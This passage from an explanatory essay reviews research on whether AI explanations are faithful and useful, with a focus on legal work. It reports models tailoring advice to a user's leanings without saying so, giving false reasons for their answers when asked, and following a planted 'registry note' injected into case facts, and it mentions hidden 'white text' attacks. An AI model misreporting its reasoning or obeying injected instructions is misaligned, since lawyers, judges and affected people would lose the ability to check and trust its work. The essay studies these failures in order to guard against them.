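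An agent can find hints outside the user's question. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models information about a user's leanings before asking for advice, for example on a county board's vote about resettling refugees. The information came in the user's message or through a tool, as either a plain summary or raw material such as an email chain. When the advice matched the user's leanings, every model was less likely to write that it was tailoring its answer if the information came through a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Every model also wrote this less often when it had to infer the leanings from raw material. Both conditions apply when a contract agent searches a lawyer's inbox and works out from her emails how much she wants the deal.

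### Changing the written reasoning

Another kind of test interferes with the reasoning instead of the question. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut a model's reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer at that point. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems.

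In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) instead introduced errors into chains of thought that had led to correct answers. They altered one step (changing a 2 to a 7, for example), deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. The table gives their results for Gemma-2-9B, a small model.

| Questions | Normal accuracy | Planted error led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
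| Exam questions in many subjects | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning puzzles | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The harder the questions were for the model, the more its answer depended on what it had written. The kind of error doesn't explain this, because altered numbers misled the model in 64.5% of cases on multi-step calculations, one of the harder sets. A figure in the last column can be low either because the model ignored its own text or because it noticed the error and corrected it. On school mathematics, it wrote out a correction only 1.6% of the time by Jia and Mu's main count, so there it mostly ignored the text.

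*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports a similar pattern from experiments that cut reasoning short in eight models. Much of what a model wrote after settling on an answer was unnecessary for questions with simple answers, but on hard mathematics and science questions the same cut removed work the model still needed.

Models can also do useful work that leaves no readable trace. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), many leading models now do better when meaningless filler, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, comes before the answer. On one set of problems, the filler raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 51.0% to 61.7%. In an earlier test, Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, and accuracy didn't improve over answering straight away.

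Even when a model's written reasoning determines its answer, asking the model about it afterwards is a poor way to find out. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. They planted a line in the reasoning telling the model to leave out Einstein, either because the model hated humans or because pseudoscientists had misused his name. Across 50 lists, the expected name appeared more than 99% of the time without the planted line and 7–44% of the time with it. The researchers then asked why the name was missing. The models gave the planted reason in 1.0–17.9% of cases when it was extreme, such as hatred of humans, and in 14.2–70.9% when it was mild. Otherwise they gave an unrelated reason, such as wanting to cover more fields.

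Final answers also leave out influences that the chain of thought mentions. In Young's study, words referring to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers. The keyword count was rough, but the gap is too large for the method to explain. A lawyer who reads only the finished review, or who asks the agent a week later why it passed clause 14, is using weaker evidence than the chain of thought the agent wrote during the review.

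### Removing the inputs that supposedly mattered

Feature attributions need a different test because they rank inputs instead of stating reasons. If a ranking is faithful, removing the top-ranked inputs should change the output more than removing the lowest-ranked ones. The lawyer ran a small version of this test when she added a cap to clause 14 and then deleted the supplier's name.

SHAP's ranking fails the test on Létoffé and colleagues' two-input model, because it puts the only input that can change the output last.

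The test can mislead too. If a contract has two faults and either is enough for rejection, correcting one at a time doesn't change the decision, so a tester may conclude that neither matters. Testers therefore have to remove inputs in groups as well as one at a time. They also have to keep the document looking like a contract, since a system may react to the damage itself. Barez and colleagues raise the same worry about deleting steps from a chain of thought.

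### The case against written reasoning as explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought isn't enough to explain a model's output unless someone has verified it by other means. They set four conditions for a faithful one:

- Each step matters, so that replacing it with its opposite would change the answer.
- The answer depends on the stated steps and not on something unstated.
- The text discloses every critical cause, though not every computation.
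- The reasoning is sound by the relevant standards, such as logic or law.

The soundness condition doesn't belong with the other three. Soundness makes something a good justification, but a faithful account of bad reasoning will contain bad reasoning, as Barez and colleagues partly concede. The other three conditions are reasonable, and models often fail to meet them.

In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using a stored pattern for adding "something near 36" to "something near 60". When researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. In another example, a model miscalculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, a few lines later without mentioning the change. It gets the right perimeter, although following its written steps would give the wrong one.

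Barez and colleagues attribute such gaps to the fact that a language model processes many things in parallel, while its text has to present one line of thought. To find the square root of 144, a model might recall the answer and calculate it at the same time, so deleting the calculation from the text would not change the answer. This weakens the evidence from deletion tests, because a step that makes no difference when deleted may still describe one of the ways the model reached the answer.

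Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify excerpts from 1,000 papers, most of them from mid-2024 to mid-2025, to find out how much researchers depend on chains of thought. In 21.7% of the papers, a method or safety argument would fail if the written reasoning weren't faithful. The share was 14 of 35 for medical AI and 3 of 13 for law and finance, though 13 papers are too few to show much about law.

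### When the model has to write things down

The hint tests count an omission as unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the explanation may only be incomplete, because a short text can't list every influence. They were answering an earlier version of the argument, *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025). When they had one small model answer the same questions repeatedly, the chance that at least one of 16 chains of thought mentioned the professor's hint rose to nearly 90%. For hints hidden in metadata, repetition made little difference. Their distinction is fair, but it doesn't help a lawyer who reads only one explanation if that explanation omits the deciding factor.

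METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) offers a stronger reply. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave models mathematics problems they had failed in all ten attempts, and added clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer, while others had to be worked out, such as an email exchange containing a puzzle whose solution, plus 4, was the answer. In 21,272 runs with clues too complex to use without written reasoning, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its working nor mentioned the clue.

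Models often failed to mention the simple clues. Even so, another language model that read the reasoning without seeing the clue detected 99% of the runs in which a model had used one, and correctly identified 96% of the runs in which it hadn't.

METR leniently passed models that worked through the clue openly, even if they wrote that the numbers came from a dream. That is enough to detect that something odd happened, but a lawyer needs the true source. METR also used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues. Still, the result fits Jia and Mu's finding that written reasoning matters more on harder tasks, and Barez and colleagues accept that researchers should judge faithfulness task by task.

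The contract agent's notes are therefore more likely to reveal one of its two failures than the other. Comparing a long contract with an insurance policy takes many steps, so the agent's notes on that comparison are probably informative. But a supplier's name can change a recommendation without any written reasoning. Chains of thought are thus weakest as evidence about simple influences, which include many biases. The filler experiments suggest that better models can also do more reasoning without writing it down, so a task that needs written reasoning today may not need it next year.

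Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8's written reasoning is a good reflection of what it then does. That would be useful to anyone monitoring an agent, but a model's written reasoning can accurately predict its next action and still omit what led to it.

### A correct memo written backwards

Does it matter whether an AI's stated reasons are its real ones if those reasons can be checked on their own merits? Suppose a company wants to know whether it may end a supply contract because of late deliveries. Before the AI agent opens the contract, it finds an email in which a senior partner at the law firm expects the answer to be yes. The agent settles on yes and then looks for support. Its memo starts from the contract and reasons step by step to that conclusion. The memo is also correct, since the termination clause covers these delays and the cited cases are real and support the point.

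The lawyer can accept this memo without knowing about the email. If she reads the clause, compares the delivery dates and checks the cases, she has good grounds for accepting the advice. People also work backwards from a conclusion, and that doesn't make a sound argument unsound.

A lawyer checking an AI agent's memo has to look for omissions as well as errors. An agent looking for support may pass over a case that points the other way, and every sentence of the memo could still be true. Unless she has reason to think the agent searched for opposing authority, she must search for it herself. How the agent did its research therefore affects how much she has to check, even though it doesn't change whether the memo is right.

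The history matters more once she considers giving the agent the next fifty questions. The table compares this agent with one that decides from the contract alone.

| What the contract allows | What the partner expects | Agent that decides from the contract | Agent that decides from the email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination | Yes | Yes, correct | Yes, correct |
| Termination | No | Yes, correct | No, wrong |
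| No termination | Yes | No, correct | Yes, wrong |
| No termination | No | No, correct | No, correct |

The two agents could produce the same memo in the first row, so checking that memo would not tell them apart. If partners usually guess correctly, the second agent will also build up a good record, but it will fail when a partner is wrong, which is when the firm most needs independent advice. The lawyer could tell the agents apart by removing the email, or reversing what it says, and running the question again.

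Checking each memo on its merits can also miss bias. For example, the contract might allow termination for "serious" delay, and a memo could reasonably argue that a three-week delay is serious or that it isn't. If the agent recommends termination when the supplier is small and patience when it is large, each memo may be sound and may leave out the supplier's size. Someone would have to compare many cases, or change only the supplier, to see the pattern. Hint tests use much the same method, and their results suggest that reading the agent's reasoning would often not be enough to find such bias.

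When a memo turns out to be wrong, an unfaithful explanation leads developers to fix the wrong fault. The memo might misread the notice period, so the developers improve how the agent reads notice periods. If the agent misread the clause to justify saying yes, it will find another justification next time. Barez and colleagues give a similar example, in which a car's vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign. If the written reasoning includes "no obstacles ahead", engineers will look for a fault in detection when the fault is in classification.

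Having a model take notes before it judges can help. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had language models choose the better of two summaries, and changed only the labels showing what kind of system had written each one. Both the choices and the stated reasons shifted with the labels. The shift was much smaller when the model first had to write notes on each summary, with quotations from the source, and then score the summaries using only those notes, which it could no longer edit.

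A law firm could likewise have the agent record what the contract and the cases say, for and against, before it drafts a conclusion. Locking the notes stops the agent from changing them to fit its conclusion. But an agent that has already read the partner's email may still choose what to note with the answer in mind, so it would be safer to withhold the email until the notes are finished.

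## Whether explanations improve the work people do with AI

Even a faithful explanation may not improve the work. Its value to the lawyer with two hundred contracts depends on whether it helps her find the ten or so the system got wrong. Researchers test whether explanations help by giving people AI advice with or without them and comparing the decisions people make. On average, explanations have improved those decisions only slightly, if at all.

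### Acceptance, appropriate reliance and joint accuracy

Acceptance is how often people follow an AI's advice. Appropriate reliance means accepting the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance means accepting wrong advice. Joint accuracy is how often the person and the AI reach the right decision together, and researchers usually hope it will be higher than either's accuracy alone.

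Suppose a lawyer and an AI system each judge whether 100 clauses are acceptable. The lawyer alone gets 70 right, and the system alone gets 80 right. The table gives three invented outcomes when she makes the final decision after seeing the system's advice.

| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Explanation that exposes errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice she accepts (of 80) | 60 | 70 | 70 |
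| Wrong advice she accepts (of 20) | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| All advice she accepts | 65 | 85 | 75 |
| Right decisions | 75 | 75 | 85 |

The persuasive explanation raises acceptance from 65 clauses to 85 without adding a single right decision, because she accepts ten more pieces of right advice and ten more pieces of wrong advice. For yes-or-no decisions like these,

joint accuracy = AI's accuracy + wrong advice rejected − right advice rejected

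Without an explanation, her score is 80 + 15 − 20 = 75. She does better than she would alone but worse than the system would alone. This is also the most common result in experiments.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) sorts decisions into eight patterns, according to whether the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final decision were right. If a lawyer has already reached the right answer, she gains nothing by accepting the same answer from the AI. Any gain depends on how she settles disagreements. The pair does better than the AI alone if she rightly overrules it more often than she sticks to a wrong answer when the AI has the right one, and better than the lawyer alone if the AI corrects her more often than it misleads her.

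Trusting an AI system is different from using it well. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out that people sometimes have to rely on a system they don't trust. They may also trust a system without judging its advice well, so a poll showing that the public trusts AI-assisted court rulings wouldn't show that judges use AI well.

### What the averages show

In early studies, people made better decisions with an AI that explained itself than they did alone, which seemed to show that explanations worked. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noted that the AI alone would have done better still. In one study, people identified fake reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone identified them 87% of the time.

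Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation: highlighted words for the reviews and a short argument for the logic questions.

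On all three tasks, people working with the AI were more accurate than either the AI or people alone, but explanations did not measurably improve their accuracy. On beer reviews, participants who saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the AI and 82% for people alone. When highlighted words were added, accuracy was 88%. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Book reviews were a partial exception, since highlights improved accuracy when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes without help, which may have taught them to be wary.

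Poor explanations weren't the whole problem, since highlights that a researcher chose by hand did not significantly improve on the software's. For the logic questions, a researcher prepared a supporting argument for every option, so even wrong recommendations came with reasonable arguments. The hint experiments showed that language models can also produce reasonable arguments for wrong answers.

Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, compared AI advice with and without explanations (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, 2022; Haag, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, 2026). Another, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), compared people working with AI to people alone and AI alone. Their *AutoAnalysis*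 (2026) repeated that comparison for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies.

The table gives effects in standard deviations, which measure how much results vary between people. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Analysis | Comparison | Evidence | Effect (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | Explanation against advice alone | 999 observations | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
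| Haag | Explanation against advice alone | 7,706 participants | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | Person with AI against person alone | 106 experiments | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | Person with AI against better partner | 106 experiments | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | Person with AI against person alone | 1,955 results | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
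| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | Person with AI against better partner | 171 results | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

AI advice clearly helps people, but adding an explanation helps them little more. Even the small gain that Haag found may be an overestimate. It was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias but only 0.05, indistinguishable from zero, in those with a low risk. The type of explanation, whether a feature attribution, a counterfactual or a set of similar examples, made no significant difference.

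The effects vary widely around the averages. Schemmer and colleagues calculated that the true effect in a new setting could lie between −0.59 and 0.74, so explanations could make people's work noticeably worse or better.

In the 2024 analysis, joint performance depended mainly on which partner was better alone. Pairs beat both partners by 0.46 on average when the person was better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. For example, people identified birds in photographs with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with an AI that scored 73%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone, the AI scored 73%, and the two together scored 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. If so, professionals will find it harder to improve on their AI systems' work as those systems overtake them.

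Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations in their 2024 analysis, but in their 2026 analysis explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). The newer result is a correlation across very different experiments, and such gains can come simply from people accepting more advice from a better AI. They don't report a similar link between explanations and outperforming the better of the person or the AI working alone.

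### Advice from language models

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary prose, which might seem more helpful than highlighted words. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations with 240 people who had experience buying or evaluating used cars. Each participant judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1, and half also read the model's reasons. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time.

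Giving reasons with the advice raised the share of correct advice that people accepted from 69.9% to 74.6%. It didn't help them reject wrong advice. Participants rejected 40.0% of wrong advice without reasons and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Overall accuracy still rose by about three percentage points, because people accepted more advice and most of it was correct.

Every group would have been more accurate if it had accepted all of the AI's advice, which was right in 75% of cases. Overall, participants rejected wrong advice in 9.7% of all cases and right advice in 20.8%, so their joint accuracy with the AI was 75 + 9.7 − 20.8 = 63.9%. The three-point gain does not by itself show that the explanations made people better at catching mistakes.

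*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes a trivia tournament in which experienced players did better with help from AI agents. It involved 23 players and 16 agents built on language models. In one part of the game, a team agreed on an answer, saw two agents' answers with explanations and confidence scores, and then made a final choice. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Always picking the better of the two agents' answers, which would require hindsight, would have scored 77.6%.

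Explanations may not have contributed much to that success. Gor and colleagues didn't run a version of the study without them, and teams cited an explanation as their reason for only 4.4% of decisions to revise an answer. They much more often cited their own knowledge (35.0%) or agreement between the agents (54.8%). The agents also used models that are now old, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

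The strongest result in favour of explanations comes from experts looking at images. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), domain experts received AI predictions either alone or with heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that influenced the prediction. The heatmaps improved the experts' performance. In a manufacturing task, the median error rate with heatmaps was one-fifth that of experts who saw only the predictions.

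Experiments with experts are still uncommon. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used novices. In the 2026 meta-analysis, crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, benefited less from AI than other participants. Lawyers or engineers might therefore use explanations better than most experiments suggest, though they would also be checking longer and more complicated work.

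### Why explanations often fail to help

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only if it helps people verify the AI's answer. If a contract system highlights the word "unlimited", the lawyer still has to find out whether the company's insurance covers unlimited liability. If the system cites page 9 of the insurance policy, she can read that page to check.

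This account fits much of the evidence. Highlighting words in a beer review doesn't save much work, because anyone checking the answer has to read the review anyway. A heatmap can direct an expert to one part of an image, where they can check for problems themselves. The robot explanations that helped people find the cause of a failure gave them facts they couldn't see.

People must also think that checking is worth the effort. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, cite work by Vasconcelos and colleagues that treats overreliance as a choice about costs and benefits, rather than simple carelessness. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, express a similar idea as a formula. In their model, a person either accepts the AI's answer or works out an answer alone. Someone who weighs only the costs to themselves accepts the AI's answer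 when

chance the AI is right ≥ chance the person would be right − (cost of the work ÷ cost of a wrong answer)

Suppose a lawyer would be right 90% of the time if she did the work herself, and the AI is right 80% of the time. The work takes an hour, and a wrong answer sets her back five hours. The threshold for accepting the AI's answer is 0.90 − 1/5 = 0.70, so she accepts it even though her own would be more accurate. If a good citation cuts the work to a quarter of an hour, the threshold rises to 0.85, and she checks the answer.

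Holstein and colleagues conclude that the remedy is to change people's incentives, not to improve explanations. But under their formula, better explanations could also help, since an explanation that makes checking easier has the same kind of effect as a reward for checking. An explanation that takes as long to check as the original work has no such effect, however accurate it is.

The formula also shows why results from paid online tasks may not apply to professionals. Bansal and colleagues paid participants five cents for each review they judged correctly, plus bonuses for high scores, so participants lost little by accepting a wrong answer. A lawyer has more to lose, but if a mistake would mostly harm her client and checking takes her own time and effort, she may still check less than the client would want.

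Fluent writing can make it seem unnecessary to check a model's answers. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes an experiment with 301 people in which Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of a language model's explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident in the model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Even the trivia experts relied on poor signals. Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of the agents' explanations and found that coherent reasoning and a good grasp of the question were among the best signs that an answer was right. But players tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or repeated the question's wording. Citing specific evidence from the question was the only leading feature that predicted both correctness and the players' trust. Players gave up wrong answers 12% more often when explanations cited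 such evidence.

### Designs that helped people catch errors

One promising design shows people the evidence and lets them draw their own conclusion. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people check the accuracy of sentences written by an AI. A second AI searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. This second AI was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for a typical person, but it did worse than people on the 280 sentences where it was least confident.

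The researchers used those 280 sentences to compare nine versions of the AI's help with no help. The table gives people's accuracy with the most useful version, which showed only search results and selected quotations.

| | No help | Search results and quotations |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI's hidden verdict was right | 71.3% | 79.3% |
| When the AI's hidden verdict was wrong | 61.5% | 64.0% |

Showing people the evidence alone helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no measurable harm when the verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right, but when it was wrong, people did significantly worse than with no help. The result with evidence alone fits Fok and Weld's account, because a quotation from a source gives people something to check.

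Dividing the work by confidence helped further. When the AI decided the sentences it was confident about and several people voted on the rest with the evidence in front of them, overall accuracy reached 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues also found in 2026 that dividing labour between people and AI was associated with better joint performance. This approach suits an AI collaborator, provided it can identify the doubtful clauses.

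Showing people evidence no longer helped in a later round, when people from the same pool had become more skilled. Their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing them everything, including the verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than they were without help. A firm that tests an explanation on new staff should therefore test it again once they have learned the job.

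Requiring people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's can also reduce overreliance, according to research that Jain and colleagues cite. Mishra and colleagues note that such measures demand more effort. The trivia teams had to answer first, and they gave up a right answer for an agent's wrong one only 1.7% of the time, but the rule may not have been the reason, since no comparison group saw the agents' answers first. A lawyer could answer first on a few important clauses, but doing so for two hundred contracts would mean doing all the work herself.

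A first answer also gives people something to compare with the AI's reasoning. Koch reports that people made better decisions about what to delegate when von Zahn and colleagues gave them explanations that showed how human and model reasoning differed. For clause 14, the system might show that the lawyer assumed the insurance covers unlimited liability, while the system found an exclusion on page 9, so she would know what to check.

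Showing disagreement within the AI was less useful. In the used-car experiment, some participants saw one verdict based on the photographs and another based on the technical details. They accepted the advice more often when the two verdicts agreed, although the experiment was designed so that agreement didn't make the advice more reliable. Disagreement didn't change their decisions. Nobody had told them what it meant, so they may not have known how to respond.

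Holstein and colleagues changed the reward instead. They had 180 people identify distorted images with an AI's help. One group earned 6 pence for every right answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus a 6-pence bonus for a right answer they had worked out themselves when the AI was unsure. The targeted bonus reduced overreliance and improved joint accuracy. A third group could earn a smaller bonus on every image, and some people pursued it at the expense of accuracy. An employer that wants staff to check AI work should allow time for the doubtful cases, since rewarding every check could encourage pointless ones.

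### What this means for the argument for explanation

These experiments weaken the claim that explaining AI advice leads to better decisions. A company that cares only about accuracy may do as well by showing the AI's confidence, or better by letting the AI handle the cases where its confidence is high. If the company adds explanations, it should choose ones that make errors easier to find, and test whether people find those errors.

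People may need explanations to answer for their work even if explanations don't make them more accurate on average. Participants in these studies didn't have to defend a decision to a client, an appeal court or an accident inquiry. A lawyer who has to tell a client why she rejected clause 14 needs a reason, whether or not it makes her more likely to be right.

The experiments show that an explanation alone does not make someone a competent check on the AI. In the used-car study, people who had read the model's reasons still accepted about 62% of its wrong advice. A lawyer who approves a contract after reading a persuasive explanation takes responsibility for the contract, even though she may not have checked it.

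A requirement that an AI system explain its work should specify what the reader must be able to find, as well as what the system must show. A law firm could test this by planting ten errors in two hundred old contracts and having some lawyers review the AI's work with its explanations and others without. It should count both the errors each group catches and the correct clauses each group wrongly changes, because a lawyer who rejects every clause would catch all ten errors.

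## What legal work requires of an explanation

Suppose a housing authority refuses a family a home because its savings exceed a limit of $100,000. The authority has applied a published rule to a fact it has found about the family's savings, and the family can dispute either. They can argue that the limit doesn't cover their kind of application, that they have only $90,000, or that the money belongs to a grandparent. If the authority had written only "refused", the family wouldn't know what to dispute and an appeal court couldn't review the reasoning. Courts can therefore set a decision aside for lack of reasons, even if the result was right.

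The European Court of Human Rights and the EU's Court of Justice both treat stated reasons as part of a fair trial, but a court need only answer the arguments that could decide the case. An appeal court may sometimes adopt the lower court's reasoning.

When AI contributes to legal work, three people need different things from an explanation.

| Recipient | What they must be able to do | What they need |
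|---|---|---|
| The lawyer who signs a document | Vouch for the law and facts in it | Sources she can open and read |
| The judge | State grounds that she holds herself | The same sources, and a record of what the AI contributed |
| The person affected | Decide whether and how to challenge the result | The rule, the facts used, and any sign that either is wrong |

### The lawyer who signs

A lawyer who signs a court submission vouches for its authorities, the statutes and earlier cases that support her argument. Language models sometimes invent them. In June 2025, the High Court in London dealt with two suspected examples in one judgment, *Ayinde*. A barrister in a housing case had cited five cases that did not exist. In a claim against a Qatari bank, 18 of the 45 cited cases did not exist. The client there had done the research himself using AI, and his solicitor had relied on it. The court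 held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, and it referred the lawyers to their regulators.

People without lawyers have the same duty not to mislead the court, according to *Judicial Guidance on AI use in Litigation*, the law firm Matheson's note on the Irish Court of Appeal's 2026 decision in *Guerin v O'Doherty*. A defendant representing themselves had used AI to write submissions that cited non-existent authorities. The duty covers "unsupported propositions" as well as invented cases, so it also applies to citing a real case that doesn't support the argument.

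An invented case is easier to catch than a misused one, because anyone with a legal database can check whether a case exists. To find out whether a real case supports the argument, the lawyer has to read it. A justification that gives a reference and a passage is enough for both checks.

### The judge who must give reasons

A judge has to do more than check sources, because the reasons in a judgment are supposed to be the judge's own. Legal scholars disagree about whether judges must disclose the considerations that actually led to the decision or may give reasons they believe justify it. On either view, a judge who signs an AI's draft without working through the case has not given reasons, because nobody has decided the case on the grounds in the text.

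Under the English judiciary's guidance of October 2025, judges are personally responsible for anything produced in their name and must read the underlying documents themselves. The guidance advises against using AI for legal analysis, or for legal research that the judge can't verify. But it doesn't generally require judges to describe the research or preparation behind a judgment, so a judge who has followed it may not need to mention using AI.

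Some scholars think a judge who uses AI should explain more than one who doesn't. Under the fullest form of this proposal, a judge would name the system and its version, say at what stage she used it and what she asked it, mark any text it wrote, and explain how she checked the output and whether it changed her mind. She would also explain, at least in outline, how the system works. Supporters expect this to make judges more critical of AI output and to give the parties something to challenge.

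One good reason to want the first part is that the answer a judge gets may depend on how someone argued the point. The Irish Times' *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (2026) reports on a study in which Oisin Suttle and David Lillis found that an AI judge could "be talked into a verdict", "sometimes to a striking degree". Judges ought to be open to persuasion, but a losing party would want to know what the AI had read and what the judge had asked it.

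The demand for technical explanations is harder to defend. Few judges could give one, and the available methods often only approximate what a system did. It also isn't clear that explanations make people more critical. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 participants made parole decisions with an AI's help. They agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time without explanations of its fairness and 56.6% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It would be better for the judge to disclose what the AI did and how she checked it, and for the court to keep records of the system's design, testing and use that an expert could examine on appeal.

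### Naming the right law without depending on it

When an AI recommends a result and names the law that supposedly requires it, a judge may assume that the result depends on that law. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) tested this assumption with an audit that kept the facts of a case the same, changed the law that the model had to apply, and checked whether its verdict changed.

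In one illustration, prison staff read a detainee's private medical letters without consent. The model must determine whether this violates Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, and then, in a second question, whether the same facts violate Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. A model that applies the article in the question should find a violation of Article 8 but probably not of Article 3.

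Sadhu and colleagues tested seven models that anyone can download, with 8 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, a rough measure of its size). They used about 30 cases for each test and told the models to name the law they relied on. The models named the right law in 66.7–100% of their answers. The table shows how often the verdict changed, with the range across models.

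| Type of case | What the researchers changed | Verdict changed, all cases | Verdict changed, cases where it should have |
|---|---|---|---|
| European human rights | The article of the Convention | 31.0–58.6% | 21.4–53.3% |
| US Supreme Court | The area of law | 30.0–76.7% | 33.3–66.7% |
| Confidentiality agreements | The contractual obligation | 43.3–50.0% | 50.0–66.7% |
| US precedents | The name of the cited case | 0.0–21.7% | Not tested |

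The last column is the most informative. An unchanged verdict can be correct, since the same facts may violate both articles or neither. Sadhu and colleagues therefore ran the test again on cases where the correct answers differed. A perfect model would have changed its verdict every time, but these models often changed it only about half the time. (This column covers fewer models, and only 10 to 12 cases per model for the confidentiality agreements.)

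The row for precedents is weaker evidence, because the researchers replaced only the name of a cited case with "Doe v. Roe" and left the surrounding text alone. If that text already showed what the case had decided, a human lawyer might well give the same answer too.

Some of the changes may also have had little to do with law. When the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning, 13.8–23.3% of the human rights verdicts changed. When they substituted a made-up authority with no legal standing, 10.0–51.7% changed, and for two of the five models tested, the made-up authority changed more verdicts than a real article did. So a verdict that changes when the law changes doesn't prove that the model applied the law.

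The main result could also mean that the models tried to apply the named article but applied it badly, rather than ignoring it. If two questions have different correct answers and a model gives the same answer to both, it must have got at least one wrong. Either way, a judge could not have taken the correct name at the top of the reasoning as a sign that the model had applied that law correctly.

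Neither model size nor legal training solved the problem. The largest model changed its verdict in 76.7% of the Supreme Court cases, the highest figure in the audit, but in only 40.0% of the human rights cases. A model trained for legal reasoning did no better overall than the general models, though the researchers had to reconstruct it from published parts. They did not test the leading commercial models, which might do better.

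Sadhu and colleagues also estimated each model's verdict from its internal activity at the end of every sentence, to try to identify when the verdict settled. After that point, the reasoning in the human rights cases mentioned the article again only 20–70% of the time. They suggest that the models name the law as a formality and then decide from the facts, but they call this a hypothesis because a model could use an article without repeating its name.

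In a final test, they added a fake "registry note" to the facts, instructing the model to find a violation. Five models gave the instructed verdict in 73.3–96.4% of the human rights cases, but they would often have found a violation without the note. The note changed their verdicts in 18.5–41.4% of cases. Even the lower figure is serious for a court, where the parties supply the documents and each wants a particular verdict. The English guidance warns judges about "white text", text that a party hides in a document so that software reads it but people don't see it.

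A lawyer can test her own system the same way. If the system reports that clause 14 breaches the company's insurance policy, she can give it the same clause with a policy that allows unlimited liability. If it still reports a breach, the mention of the policy in its first report was not evidence that the system had applied the policy.

### Passages that a lawyer wouldn't choose

Another way to explain a legal prediction is to highlight the passages that produced it. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, tried this with LEGAL-BERT, an older and much smaller language model trained on legal text. They trained it to predict, from the facts of a case, whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, then used two methods to extract the passages behind its predictions.

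Two tests of whether the passages were faithful measured how the model's confidence changed, first when only those passages were kept and then when they were removed. Higher scores are better on both tests. The MaRC method scored 0.61 on the first and 0.78 on the second, the ISR method scored 0.28 and 0.62, and passages chosen at random scored 0.25 and 0.45. ISR therefore did little better than chance on the first test.

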